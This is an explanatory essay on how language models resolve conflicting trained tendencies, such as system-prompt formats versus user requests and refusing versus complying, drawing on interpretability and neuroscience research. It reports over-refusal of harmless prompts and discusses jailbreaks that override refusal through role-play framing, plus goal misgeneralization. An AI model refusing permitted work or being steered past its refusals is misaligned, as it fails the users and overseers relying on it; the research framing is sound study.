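# Arbitration among conflicting learned tendencies in AI models, and what it explains about alignment failures

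## Background: how one model comes to have tendencies that pull apart

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly computing what is likely to come next, given everything written so far. Companies that build products on such a model usually begin every conversation with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user does not normally see. If the system prompt calls for valid JSON, a format of braces and quotation marks that other software can read, and the user asks for an explanation of machine learning in plain English only, with no JSON or code, no reply can satisfy both.

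Neither instruction is hard to follow. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions of this kind. When an instruction came alone, every model followed it at least 94% of the time on average. When both instructions appeared in one conversation, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% in one model to 96% in another. Inability to write JSON cannot explain this spread, so something else determines which instruction a model follows.

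Arbitration is whatever determines which of two conflicting tendencies a model follows, beyond the strength each has alone. A tendency is a learned disposition to produce a certain kind of output in certain contexts. Arbitration matters to people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, because several familiar failures look like the conflict between JSON and prose, with more at stake. Whether they really are such conflicts depends on what happens inside the network and how the model learned the tendencies.

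### Three lessons, one set of weights

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, developers feed the model an enormous collection of documents and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next word a little better. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document this process unusually well in *Olmo 3*, because they released the data and the intermediate versions of their models along with the final ones. They pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

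A model trained this way learns to continue text. Documents are repetitive, in that a bulleted list tends to go on as one and a name that has appeared once is likely to appear again, so good prediction includes copying patterns from the context. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but no special tendency to help. Given a customer's letter of complaint, it may well write the letter's next paragraph. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as a difference between the objective of predicting the next token on a web page and the objective developers want, "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely".

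Instruction tuning supplies the missing disposition. Developers collect instructions with good answers and train the model further to predict those answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this step as drawing out and formatting abilities the base model already has, more than adding new ones. The model then usually learns from judgements of its answers. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank the model's outputs, trained a second model (the reward model) to predict the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights so that its outputs score higher. Many later pipelines skip the reward model and directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

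This training uses very little data compared with pretraining: about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 with rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Even so, raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion, so instilling a disposition to comply evidently takes little data.

A model that complies with everything will also help people hurt one another, so developers add training examples in which the right answer is to decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 base model gave unsafe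 answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 3.0% after instruction tuning and 3.9% at the end of training. The base model's other answers were not necessarily refusals, since a rambling continuation that helps nobody also counts as safe.

Refusal also spills over onto requests that merely look harmful. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built harmless twins of harmful prompts by swapping the dangerous words for innocent ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, almost never complied with the harmful versions, and in one of the two test sets it refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. (Human raters accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so the true figure is probably lower.)

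Models learn to continue text, comply with requests and refuse them in overlapping stages of training, not one after another. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instruction data into a middle stage of 100 billion tokens, well before fine-tuning. Of the 2.15 million prompts in the fine-tuning set for their instruction-following model, about 110,000 concerned safety and about 137,000 trained the model to follow instructions exactly. All of this data updates the same weights, much of it in the same training run.

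This procedure does not guarantee that the resulting dispositions agree. Each training example favours a particular output for a particular input. If the example contains a conflict, it also shows which side should win, but in all other conflicts the outcome depends on how the model generalizes. OpenAI has since built one compromise into the reward. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so the reward is zero if an answer is either useless or completely unsafe. This trains the balance between helping and avoiding harm on safety-related prompts, but it doesn't determine how the model will resolve other conflicts, such as whether to answer in JSON or prose.

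### From prompt to reply

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software splits the input into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), fairly small by today's standards, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP block. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so a head at the end of the prompt can fetch something about the word "JSON" from the system prompt. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, a simple neural network) works on each position separately. Both read the current vector, compute something and add the result back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and think of it as a shared channel that earlier components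 use to pass results to later ones. Attention reaches only backwards, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole input. To affect the first word of the reply, either instruction must change the vector at that position.

After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector at that position into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If the opening brace of a JSON object has a logit of 5 and the word "Machine" has a logit of 3, the brace is e², or about 7.4, times as probable, regardless of the other logits. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. The first pick may greatly affect the rest of the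 output, because after a brace the tendency to continue favours more JSON.

A network's activations are the numbers inside it at a given moment, and 4,096 of them define a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of those numbers. The point's position along a direction often corresponds to a recognizable property, such as the language of the text, and several standard research tools look for such directions or modify them.

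A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. The probe in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. If a probe can predict from the activations at some point in the network that a reply will be JSON, that information is present there, but the network may not use it.

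Steering goes further by changing the activations while the model is writing. The researcher adds a chosen direction v, multiplied by a strength α, so that the activation h becomes h + αv, and checks whether the replies change from prose to JSON. If α is too large, the text breaks down. At one setting, Balp-Straffon and colleagues got repetition loops in 98.3% of the outputs.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting the output of one attention head to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the JSON replies disappear, the head mattered for them, though removing its contribution may have damaged the model more generally. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) uses a milder, related method that changes only a few of the numbers that determine how much information one position takes from another.

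Activation patching uses two inputs, such as one that yields JSON and one that yields prose. The researcher records the model's activations on the first input, then runs the model on the second, replacing one activation with its recorded counterpart. If the reply flips from prose to JSON, the replaced activation carries information that affects the output format. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, researchers repeat this swap across many components to try to map the circuit behind a behaviour.

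### Four failures that look like contests

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce something it would refuse if asked directly. Suppose a model declines to insult the user's brother, then writes the same insult when the user asks for a scene in which a pirate greets a sailor who has the brother's name. In 2023, Alexander Wei and colleagues attributed such cases partly to "competing objectives".

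Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. For example, suppose a robot learned to tidy up in rooms where the bin always stood beside the door. If someone moves the bin, the robot might still pick up the rubbish and carry it to the door.

A model violates the instruction hierarchy when it fails to respect the ranking of instructions by their source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has five levels of authority (root, system, developer, user and guideline), and a higher level overrides a lower one. The October 2026 revision contains an updated chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Most researchers use "system prompt" for the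 instructions of whoever built the product, but OpenAI would place those instructions at the developer level because it keeps the system level for itself. Under either usage, a model that answers the opening example in prose has broken the ranking.

In a value trade-off, two things that training favours conflict, and no instruction ranks them. For example, a user might show the model a clumsy poem for a friend's wedding and ask whether it is any good. Honesty favours one reply and kindness another. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganized its guidance around five values, including both honesty and care. A value trade-off is a failure only if the model resolves it in a way its developers did not intend, or resolves it differently when only the wording of the question changes.

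The four look similar from the outside. In each, the model can produce the right output, and often does on a simpler input, but the troublesome input seems to trigger something that favours a different output, and the model gives that one instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, note that many safety problems can be framed as conflicts between instructions, such as a jailbreak, in which a user's instruction overrides a standing instruction to be safe.

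But describing these cases as failures of arbitration doesn't show that they are. The robot may have only ever learned to go to the door, with no second goal that lost out. The model that wrote the pirate scene may never have represented the request as one for an insult, in which case there was no conflict with its tendency to refuse. Calling all four cases failures of arbitration assumes four things about the inside of the network, any of which could be false even if the behaviour looked exactly the same.

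## What it means for a model to arbitrate

These assumptions describe what students of animal behaviour call a selection problem. *The Basal Ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) describes it as a situation in which several systems compete for a resource that only one of them can use at a time. For example, a thirsty animal that notices a predator can't use its legs both to stay at the water and to run away. In a language model, the resource is the next token and often, through it, the whole reply.

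Competitors are two or more tendencies that are active on the same input and call for incompatible outputs. A conflict case is an input on which no output can satisfy all the competitors. Both definitions depend on the model as well as the prompt. For example, a system prompt may ask for JSON while the user asks for prose. If the system prompt no longer influences the model, no tendency to produce JSON is active, so the input is not a conflict case for that model, even if it looks like one to a person reading the transcript.

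Arbitration is whatever decides between competing tendencies beyond the strength of each one alone. An arbiter is a distinct part of the network that carries out arbitration, and a network may arbitrate without one. Redgrave and colleagues describe biological circuits in which selection is "emergent", meaning that the circuit as a whole switches from one behaviour to another without any identifiable component that only does the selecting.

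The claim worth testing is that two learned tendencies were both active before the model ranked its possible next tokens, and that something settled the conflict between them. The ranking itself could also be called a competition, because softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, so one token can gain only at the expense of others. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it has ranked "Paris" above "Lyon" and "banana". But "competition" in this sense describes an untrained network's output just as well, and explains nothing about either network.

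### Strength and weighting

Suppose someone wraps a harmful request in a persuasive story. Let s(refuse) be the strength with which the prompt activates the tendency to refuse, s(comply) the strength of the tendency to comply, and a and b the weights the two get when they meet. The margin is the difference between the model's scores for the two outputs:

margin = a · s(refuse) − b · s(comply)

If the strengths are 4 and 3 and both weights are 1, the margin is 1. With refusing and complying as the only options, softmax gives refusal a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Suppose that after further training the model refuses this prompt only 27% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of −1. Halving either the weight a or the strength s(refuse) would produce that margin, since 2 − 3 = −1. The formula contains only the product of the two, so no amount of data from this conflict can distinguish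 a weaker tendency from a changed weighting.

A developer would want to know whether the model's tendency to refuse has weakened or whether its weight relative to other tendencies has changed. If the tendency has weakened, more training on refusals might restore it, but would probably also cause more needless refusals. If the weighting has changed, the tendency is still at full strength, and the developer would do better to work on how the model resolves the conflict.

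What separates the two explanations is the solo baseline, which is how reliably the model expresses a tendency when nothing opposes it. Suppose that a tendency of strength s, acting alone, competes against a score of zero, so that the model expresses it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The two explanations then make different predictions:

| | Refusal alone | Compliance alone | Margin in the conflict | Refusal in the conflict |
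|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 98% | 95% | 1 | 73% |
| a halved | 98% | 95% | −1 | 27% |
| s(refuse) halved | 88% | 95% | −1 | 27% |

This gives a test for arbitration, which is whether an intervention changes the outcome of the conflict while leaving both solo baselines intact. The test assumes that a applies only when the tendencies conflict. If a also scaled down refusal when nothing competed with it, the definition would count that effect as part of refusal's strength. The test also assumes that each tendency can be observed alone, which is easier for some than for others. A request for JSON with no competing instruction isolates the formatting tendency, but a blunt harmful request doesn't quite isolate refusal, because a model that has learned to follow instructions presumably has some tendency to follow this one too.

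Baselines near 100% cause more trouble because they can hide a large change in a tendency's strength. If s(refuse) is 8, the model refuses 99.97% of the time when nothing opposes refusal. At half that strength, it still refuses 98% of the time. An experimenter with 100 test prompts would expect about two failures instead of none, and might well report that the baseline had not moved. But against a compliance tendency of strength 6, halving s(refuse) changes the margin from 2 to −2 and lowers the refusal rate from 88% to 12%.

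The experiment with JSON and prose has this weakness, because the high baselines that Balp-Straffon and colleagues found rule out inability but not unequal strength. By the same arithmetic, a baseline of 94% corresponds to a strength of about 2.8, and one of 99.9% to about 6.9. If two instructions with those baselines conflicted, the stronger one would win 98% of the time, even with both weights at 1.

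One way around the ceiling is to use the model's scores instead of counting its answers, and to weaken the inputs until the scores spread out. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) does both with four models that take images and text. Each of its 2,765 questions pairs a passage supporting one answer with a picture supporting another, such as a description of a grey sky with a photograph of a blue one. A model might follow the passage because the passage is stronger evidence or because the model gives text more weight. Earlier reports that such models rely too much on text therefore face the same identification problem.

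Barua and colleagues measured the margin between the two answers with both sources present, with each source alone and with neither. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages at random, in steps, so that each source ranged from clear to useless. Then they fitted this formula:

margin = β(text) · e(text) + β(image) · e(image) + prior

Here e is what a source adds to the margin when it is the only one present, the prior is the margin when neither source is present, and the two βs are the weights. The formula is a weighted sum, which the researchers derived from Bayesian statistics. They fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source, then used them to predict cases with both degraded. The predictions accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in the margin in three of the models and 69% in the fourth. When they fixed both weights at 1, so that only the e values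 mattered, the figures fell to between 48% and 72%.

So something beyond solo strength did affect the outcome in these models. The fitted weights also show how a model can follow the text more often while giving the image more weight, if the text is the stronger evidence. These are conflicts between sources of evidence, and conflicts between refusing and complying may work differently. Still, claiming that a jailbreak changed a model's weighting requires measurements of this kind.

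### Four ways to settle a conflict

The simplest possibility is an additive model, in which each competitor adds to the scores of the outputs it favours and the largest total wins, with no separate arbiter. This is a natural guess for a transformer, since every component adds its result to the residual stream. *Competition of Mechanisms*, often a starting point for this view, studied prompts that contradict a fact the model knows. It traced how either copying the prompt or recalling the fact becomes dominant, and identified attention positions that control how strong a mechanism is. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) found a similar contest in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, but both answers' scores barely changed in the first 15 layers, and removing the most influential heads worked less well.

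Additive mechanisms can also cooperate. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that models recall facts through several distinct mechanisms, none sufficient alone, whose contributions add up to the right answer. In a conflict, the contributions add in the same way, but some favor a different answer. The results of Barua and colleagues also fit an additive model. Adding a term that let the strength of one source change the influence of the other did not improve the predictions. By the definition above, an additive model with unequal weights arbitrates, even though it has no separate component that decides between the sources.

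A gate is a component that passes one competitor on and blocks the other. With an ideal gate, the loser's strength stops mattering. If the gate has let refusal through, raising s(comply) from 3 to 3.9 changes nothing, whereas under addition it would cut the margin from 1 to 0.1. Redgrave and colleagues list this suppression of the loser among the properties a good selector should have, because an animal that has decided to run should not make drinking movements as it runs. The vision-language models did not behave like an ideal gate, since a rule that followed only the more confident source accounted for just 45% to 61% of the variation.

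A gate in a real network may be much messier than the ideal. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the components that turn the detection of a sensitive topic into a refusal. In Qwen3-8B, an open model, an attention head in layer 17 attends to the sensitive words, and heads in later layers amplify a signal towards refusal. Removing the early head reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads tested, although the early head accounts for less than 1% of the direct effect on the output. Frank calls it a gate but stresses that it is a trigger, not a self-contained switch. Another model, Phi-4-mini, still refused all 30 test prompts after the corresponding head was removed. The head Frank found seems to start one of the competing tendencies rather than choose between them.

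Selection by estimated reliability favors the competitor more likely to be right, rather than the stronger one. The standard way to combine two estimates of the same quantity is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) applies this formula to language models. Suppose an image suggests that a line is 10 cm long, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and a caption suggests 16 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The precisions are 1 and 0.25, so the image gets 80% of the weight and the best estimate is 11.2 cm. Refusing and complying can't be averaged this way, so the model would have to follow the more reliable competitor alone.

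Models shift towards the more reliable source, but often too little. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) estimated each source's reliability from a model's errors with that source alone, calculated the ideal weights and compared them with the weights the model used. In all six models, the weight on the image rose with the ideal weight. When five of the models got no instruction to combine the sources, it rose only 0.21 to 0.71 times as much as the ideal weight.

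This does not show that any model keeps an estimate of reliability. A blurred image yields a weaker preference for any answer, so a model that just adds up preferences will rely on the image less without estimating its reliability. To show that a model selects sources by reliability, researchers would have to find an internal quantity that tracks reliability and show that altering it changes which source wins, while each source on its own still supports its answer as strongly as before.

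Finally, a model can settle a conflict in writing. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the system prompt specifies JSON and the user asks for prose, a model can note the conflict in its reasoning, recall that the system prompt ranks higher, and answer in JSON. This would be the easiest kind of arbitration to study, since anyone can read it. But *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing personas to adopt, with no rule about which took priority, and found that the models acknowledged the conflict when asked directly but often didn't mention it while doing the task. They still frequently favoured one persona, and even some apparent compromises leaned to one side.

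Written reasoning also leaves part of the question unanswered. The network produces the reasoning token by token, and something has to determine whether it favors the system prompt or the user. If a model writes "the user clearly wants prose, so I'll ignore the format", that sentence may settle the conflict, or it may describe an outcome that was already fixed when the model read the prompt. One could test this by replacing the sentence with its opposite and checking whether the answer changes.

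### Where the idea comes from

Redgrave and colleagues compared several designs that might solve the selection problem in an animal's brain. One, used in some robots, gives behaviours fixed priorities, so that some always override others. OpenAI's ranking of instructions is also such a scheme, at least as written. In another design, every competitor inhibits every other, so that a small lead grows into a clear win. This takes n(n − 1) connections for n competitors, or 90 for ten. A central switch needs only two connections per competitor, one in each direction, or 20 for ten. The researchers proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, are such a switch, though they thought much selection elsewhere in the brain happens without a central device.

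This remains a hypothesis. In *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020) built a simulation that selects actions, but noted that researchers still debate which parts are involved and how they interact. The argument from wiring also doesn't carry over to transformers, where all components already share the residual stream and a new competitor needs no new connections. Redgrave and colleagues also argued that a central selector has to compare competitors in a common currency. A language model's logits already provide one, which makes it easier to see how the model could work without an arbiter.

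The word "arbitration" entered this subject mainly through research on habits. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) considers two ways a brain might choose an action. A habitual, or model-free, controller stores a single value for each action, based on the rewards that action has produced. It can use this value quickly, but the value changes slowly. A planning, or model-based, controller works out the consequences of each action step by step.

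Experimenters can distinguish planning from habit in rats. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then let the rat press the lever again without delivering any food. A rat that plans presses less, while a rat that acts from habit keeps pressing because its stored value for pressing hasn't changed. Moderately trained rats behave like planners, but extensive training on a simple task makes them act from habit.

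Damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, keeps even heavily trained rats sensitive to the change in the food, while damage to certain prefrontal areas makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Each controller can evidently guide behavior when the other is disabled. Daw and colleagues proposed that when both are working, the brain uses whichever controller's estimate of an action's value is more certain. The more certain estimate may be the lower one, so certainty is not the same as strength.

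Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, looked for the arbiter in people. Volunteers in a brain scanner moved through virtual rooms to collect coins, and were told in each round which colours of coin they could exchange for money, according to Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*. The model that best fitted their choices tracked how far each controller's predictions differed from what happened and gave more control to the more reliable one. Activity in two prefrontal regions tracked both the reliability of each controller and the result of comparing the two. The connection between these regions and an area involved in habits also changed with the balance of control, which suggests that the arbiter works by suppressing habits.

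Brain scans of this kind show correlations, and later work found that arbitration depends on more than reliability. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, people planned more as the task became more complex, but fell back on habit when it was both complex and uncertain. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* notes that it has remained hard to confirm how neural circuits would carry out arbitration.

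The identification problem also affects interventions on the human brain. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) disrupted a region on the right side of the prefrontal cortex and found that people relied more on habit. The disruption may have changed the weighting of the two controllers or just made people worse at planning. Their choices would shift the same way in either case, so we can't tell which happened from the choices alone.

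The two controllers may not even be separate. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, examined a brain signal that researchers had associated with the habitual controller. They found that it reflected the planner's predictions as well as the habitual controller's, in the same proportions as people's choices did. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* also raises the possibility that the planner trains the habitual controller by giving it examples, and never needs to take over from it. The equivalent in a language model would be training that makes its response to a conflict another habit, so that it doesn't arbitrate when the conflict arises.

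In AI alignment, the closest earlier idea to arbitration is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022. It holds that reinforcement learning, in brains and in artificial networks, builds up many partial values, or shards, which Udell and Noosphere89 define as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations". A shard becomes active in situations like those where it led to reward, and then, in the theory's metaphor, bids for the kinds of plans that were rewarded. The agent's behavior depends on the bids of all the active shards.

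The obvious complaint is that one can tell such a story about any behaviour. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, which is sympathetic to the theory, calls it a "dreadful problem" that nobody could quantify the theory's concepts, which made any particular explanation hard to prove wrong. As a start, it offers a toy agent with one shard that likes doughnuts and another that likes being thin. A doughnut in the room gives the first shard 10 bids and the second 1, a mirror gives the first 1 and the second 10, and a doughnut next door gives the first 5.

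The table leaves open how contributions to a shard's bids combine. With doughnuts both in the room and next door, the doughnut shard has 15 bids if contributions add up and 50 if they multiply, and only experiments could tell which is right. In the discussion of the proposal, its author gives a reasonable standard for rejecting a shard model of, for instance, a maze-solving network with one shard for cheese and another for the top right corner. The model would fail if no consistent function from situations to bids predicted the network's moves, or if the only function that did was a list of every situation with its move. The bids in the table correspond to s(refuse) and s(comply), but nothing in it corresponds to a and b. As it stands, the toy model is additive and gives no reason to expect an arbiter.

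### The argument in four premises

The case for seeing alignment failures as failures of arbitration can now be put as four premises:

- P1: the competitors exist separately.
- P2: both are active in the conflict.
- P3: the outcome can change while neither competitor does.
- P4: one process settles many kinds of conflict.

If all four are true, the same fault could cause both jailbreaks and violations of the instruction hierarchy, and fixing one might help fix the other.

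P1 would be false if the two tendencies were one. A model might simply estimate how harmful a request is, refuse above some threshold and comply below it. Refusing and complying would then be two ends of one scale, and weakening either would strengthen the other. Evidence for P1 would resemble the evidence from the rats, in which one kind of damage removes habit and spares planning while another does the reverse. In a language model, one intervention would stop it refusing blunt harmful requests without changing how it handles harmless ones, and another would do the opposite.

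P2 requires the losing tendency to have contributed to the margin, which was the doubt about the pirate scene. This can be tested by removing that tendency and seeing whether the margin changes. Finding the harmfulness of the request with a probe would not be enough, since the network may not use that information. If refusal contributes 2 and compliance 3, compliance wins with a margin of −1. Removing refusal should then move the margin to −3, even though the model complies either way. If the margin doesn't change, P2 is false for that prompt.

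P3 matters most because without it, arbitration adds nothing to an account based on strength. The evidence would count against P3 if every intervention that flipped a conflict also shifted a solo baseline by enough to explain the flip. In the example with strengths 4 and 3, lowering s(refuse) to 2 or raising s(comply) to 5 is enough to move the margin from 1 to −1. The first change would lower the refusal baseline from 98% to 88%. The second would raise the compliance baseline only from 95% to 99%, which is easy to miss, so showing that the baselines held steady requires precise measurement.

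Several existing studies come close to meeting this test. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of political censorship, infers what it calls routing when an intervention changes a model's response to a topic but not its detection of the topic. This condition is weaker than P3, because a model may still recognize a topic perfectly well after losing its tendency to refuse. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) computes an "arbitration vector" that can shift a model between copying from the context and recalling from memory. That name is justified only if copying and recall each work as well as before when nothing opposes them.

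*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out a limit of earlier steering work: the unedited model may not use a direction to choose, even if steering along it controls the choice. The paper therefore swaps activation values between prompts that give a claim high authority and prompts that give it low authority, so that the intervention stays within differences the model produces by itself. A convincing case for P3 would need an intervention like this as well as the solo baselines.

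P4 is trivially true if it means only that different kinds of conflict share some computation, because all conflicts in a language model end in the same softmax and, under the additive model, go through the same addition. To be informative, P4 must mean that they share something more specific, such as a gate or a set of weights. That version would be false if an intervention that reversed the outcome of conflicts between JSON and prose had no effect on conflicts between refusing and complying, and every other pair tested gave the same result.

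Neuroscience provides some support for P4. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* examined how people weigh what they learn from others against what they learn for themselves, and found activity in a prefrontal region that overlaps with the one Lee and colleagues had linked to habits and planning. This overlap is weak evidence of a shared process, since a single region can do several things. P4 could also be false even if the other three premises are true. Each conflict would then have its own arbitration, and a developer who had fixed how a model chooses between JSON and prose would have to fix jailbreaks separately.

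## How an internal contest can be measured

To test the premises, researchers need a conflict in which each side has one recognizable answer. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts that say the capital of Poland is London and then ask for Poland's capital. A model answers "Warsaw" if it recalls what it learned in pretraining and "London" if it copies from the prompt. Neither habit is always right, since a prompt may correct an outdated fact or contain a lie. But a program can score the two answers over thousands of prompts, which is probably why this contest between memory and context is the best studied.

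### Matched conditions

The measurement starts with several versions of each prompt. The conflict version contains the false statement. The solo version for recall omits it, so the model can only use recall. The solo version for copying asks about something the model cannot recall, such as the capital of an invented country described in the prompt. Most of the experiments below include the solo version for recall but not the one for copying.

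In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models and added five other kinds of fact. When a prompt named the wrong author for a book, the smaller models almost never gave the right one. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights could not name the author without the false statement either, so their wrong answers don't show that they chose the prompt over a conflicting memory. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled 85% or more of the facts, so false statements about these did conflict with what the models had learned.

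A solo baseline also has to use the same wording as the conflict it is compared with, because wording can change the result. Given the same false statement, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0% of the time in a question-and-answer format and 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also used a same-channel control, in which both instructions come from the same source. Suppose a model picks JSON over prose 70% of the time in this control. If it still picks JSON 70% of the time when only the JSON instruction comes from the system prompt, the source made no difference. The contest over capitals has no exact equivalent because memory isn't part of the prompt, and the closest control is a prompt that contradicts itself.

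Comparing these conditions can show that each tendency exists, as P1 requires, but not that the two are separate. The comparison also provides the baselines for P3. It does not settle P2, because a tendency that works well alone may be inactive when the two conflict.

### The margin at each layer

Researchers can estimate the margin before the last layer with a technique called the logit lens, which applies the unembedding step to the residual stream after an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. Let z(ℓ, t) be the resulting score for token t after layer ℓ, A the set of tokens that can begin one answer, and B the set for the other. The margin at layer ℓ is

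m(ℓ) = max z(ℓ, a) − max z(ℓ, b)

where a ranges over A and b over B. For the Polish question, A contains "Warsaw" and B contains "London". For refusing and complying, A might contain "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and B "Sure" and "Here". The sets should be about the same size, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a related margin, between the right answer and the best-scoring alternative of any kind. When a margin instead compares two fixed sets of answers, a word outside both sets, such as "the", can't affect it, so researchers also have to report how often the model gives neither answer.

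In every model family that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the logit lens showed a decisive gap between the two capitals only in the second half of the network. The contest may start earlier, however. The logit lens is biased, as *IG-Lens* (2026) notes, and its estimates can rise and fall with depth. It also detects only information that already has the form of a next word. A probe may find the same information earlier, although a probe that decodes well can still give a direction that works badly for steering.

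The layerwise margin therefore shows at which layer a preference becomes visible as an answer. It provides a graded outcome for P3 but can't establish P1 or P2. Because the margin is the difference between two scores, a rise in "London" looks the same as a fall in "Warsaw", so it helps to plot both scores as well.

### What moves the margin

The residual stream is a sum, so researchers can split the final margin into contributions from individual heads and MLP blocks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the difference between this method, direct logit attribution, and the logit lens: the lens shows where an answer becomes visible, and attribution shows which component writes it. If a head adds the vector o at the last position, and u(Warsaw) and u(London) are the vectors that score the two words in the unembedding step, the head contributes

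o · (u(Warsaw) − u(London))

to the margin, apart from a scaling factor that all components share. A head that raises "Warsaw" by 0.5 and "London" by 2 contributes −1.5. A head that lowers "London" by 1.5 and leaves "Warsaw" alone contributes +1.5, although it has recalled nothing. The contributions add up for logits but not for probabilities, because softmax is not linear.

Attribution finds candidates for the two competitors, which is a first step towards P1. It misses components that act mainly through other components, like the early head that Frank found. Researchers have to use ablation or activation patching to establish a cause, and they can test P2 the same way.

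Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, did this with models that take images and text. Each prompt gave a false fact about a building, a celebrity or a work of art, then either named the subject or showed a picture of it. The researchers kept only cases in which the model recognized the subject and recalled the true fact when nothing contradicted it. Asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% of the time when it showed a picture. (The gap varied a lot between models and questions, and the larger Gemma-3-27B had hardly any.)

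They then disabled the MLP blocks at the subject's position, five layers at a time. The margin moved strongly towards the false answer for pictured subjects but much less for named ones, so memory seems to have contributed little when the subject was named. Next they blocked attention from the name to the false statement, and the margin swung towards the remembered answer. Most of that swing disappeared when they put back the MLP outputs from the ordinary run. Attention to the false statement had evidently kept the MLP blocks from retrieving the fact.

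For named subjects, memory lost because something blocked it early on, not because copying outweighed it at the end, so the process is closer to a gate than to addition. Read strictly, P2 requires the losing tendency to contribute to the margin, which makes it false or nearly false for these prompts, even though the model had stored the fact and would otherwise have used it. Pictures seem to avoid the block because the network needs more layers to recognize them than to recognize names. When the researchers copied a picture's activations from a late layer into the first one, the rate of answers from memory fell to near the rate for names.

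### Doses, transfer and controls

An intervention is more convincing if its effect grows with its size. Researchers multiply a component's output, or a steering direction, by a series of values and plot the results. They can also vary the strength of the input. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model favoured it in 85% to 97% of prompts. If contributions add up in log-odds, the probability of an answer should follow a smooth S-shaped curve, whereas with an ideal gate it should jump.

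One curve can't separate strength from weight, so a test of P3 has to measure three curves at the same doses: the conflict, recall alone and copying alone. Under P3, there should be a range of doses in which the conflict curve moves and the other two stay level.

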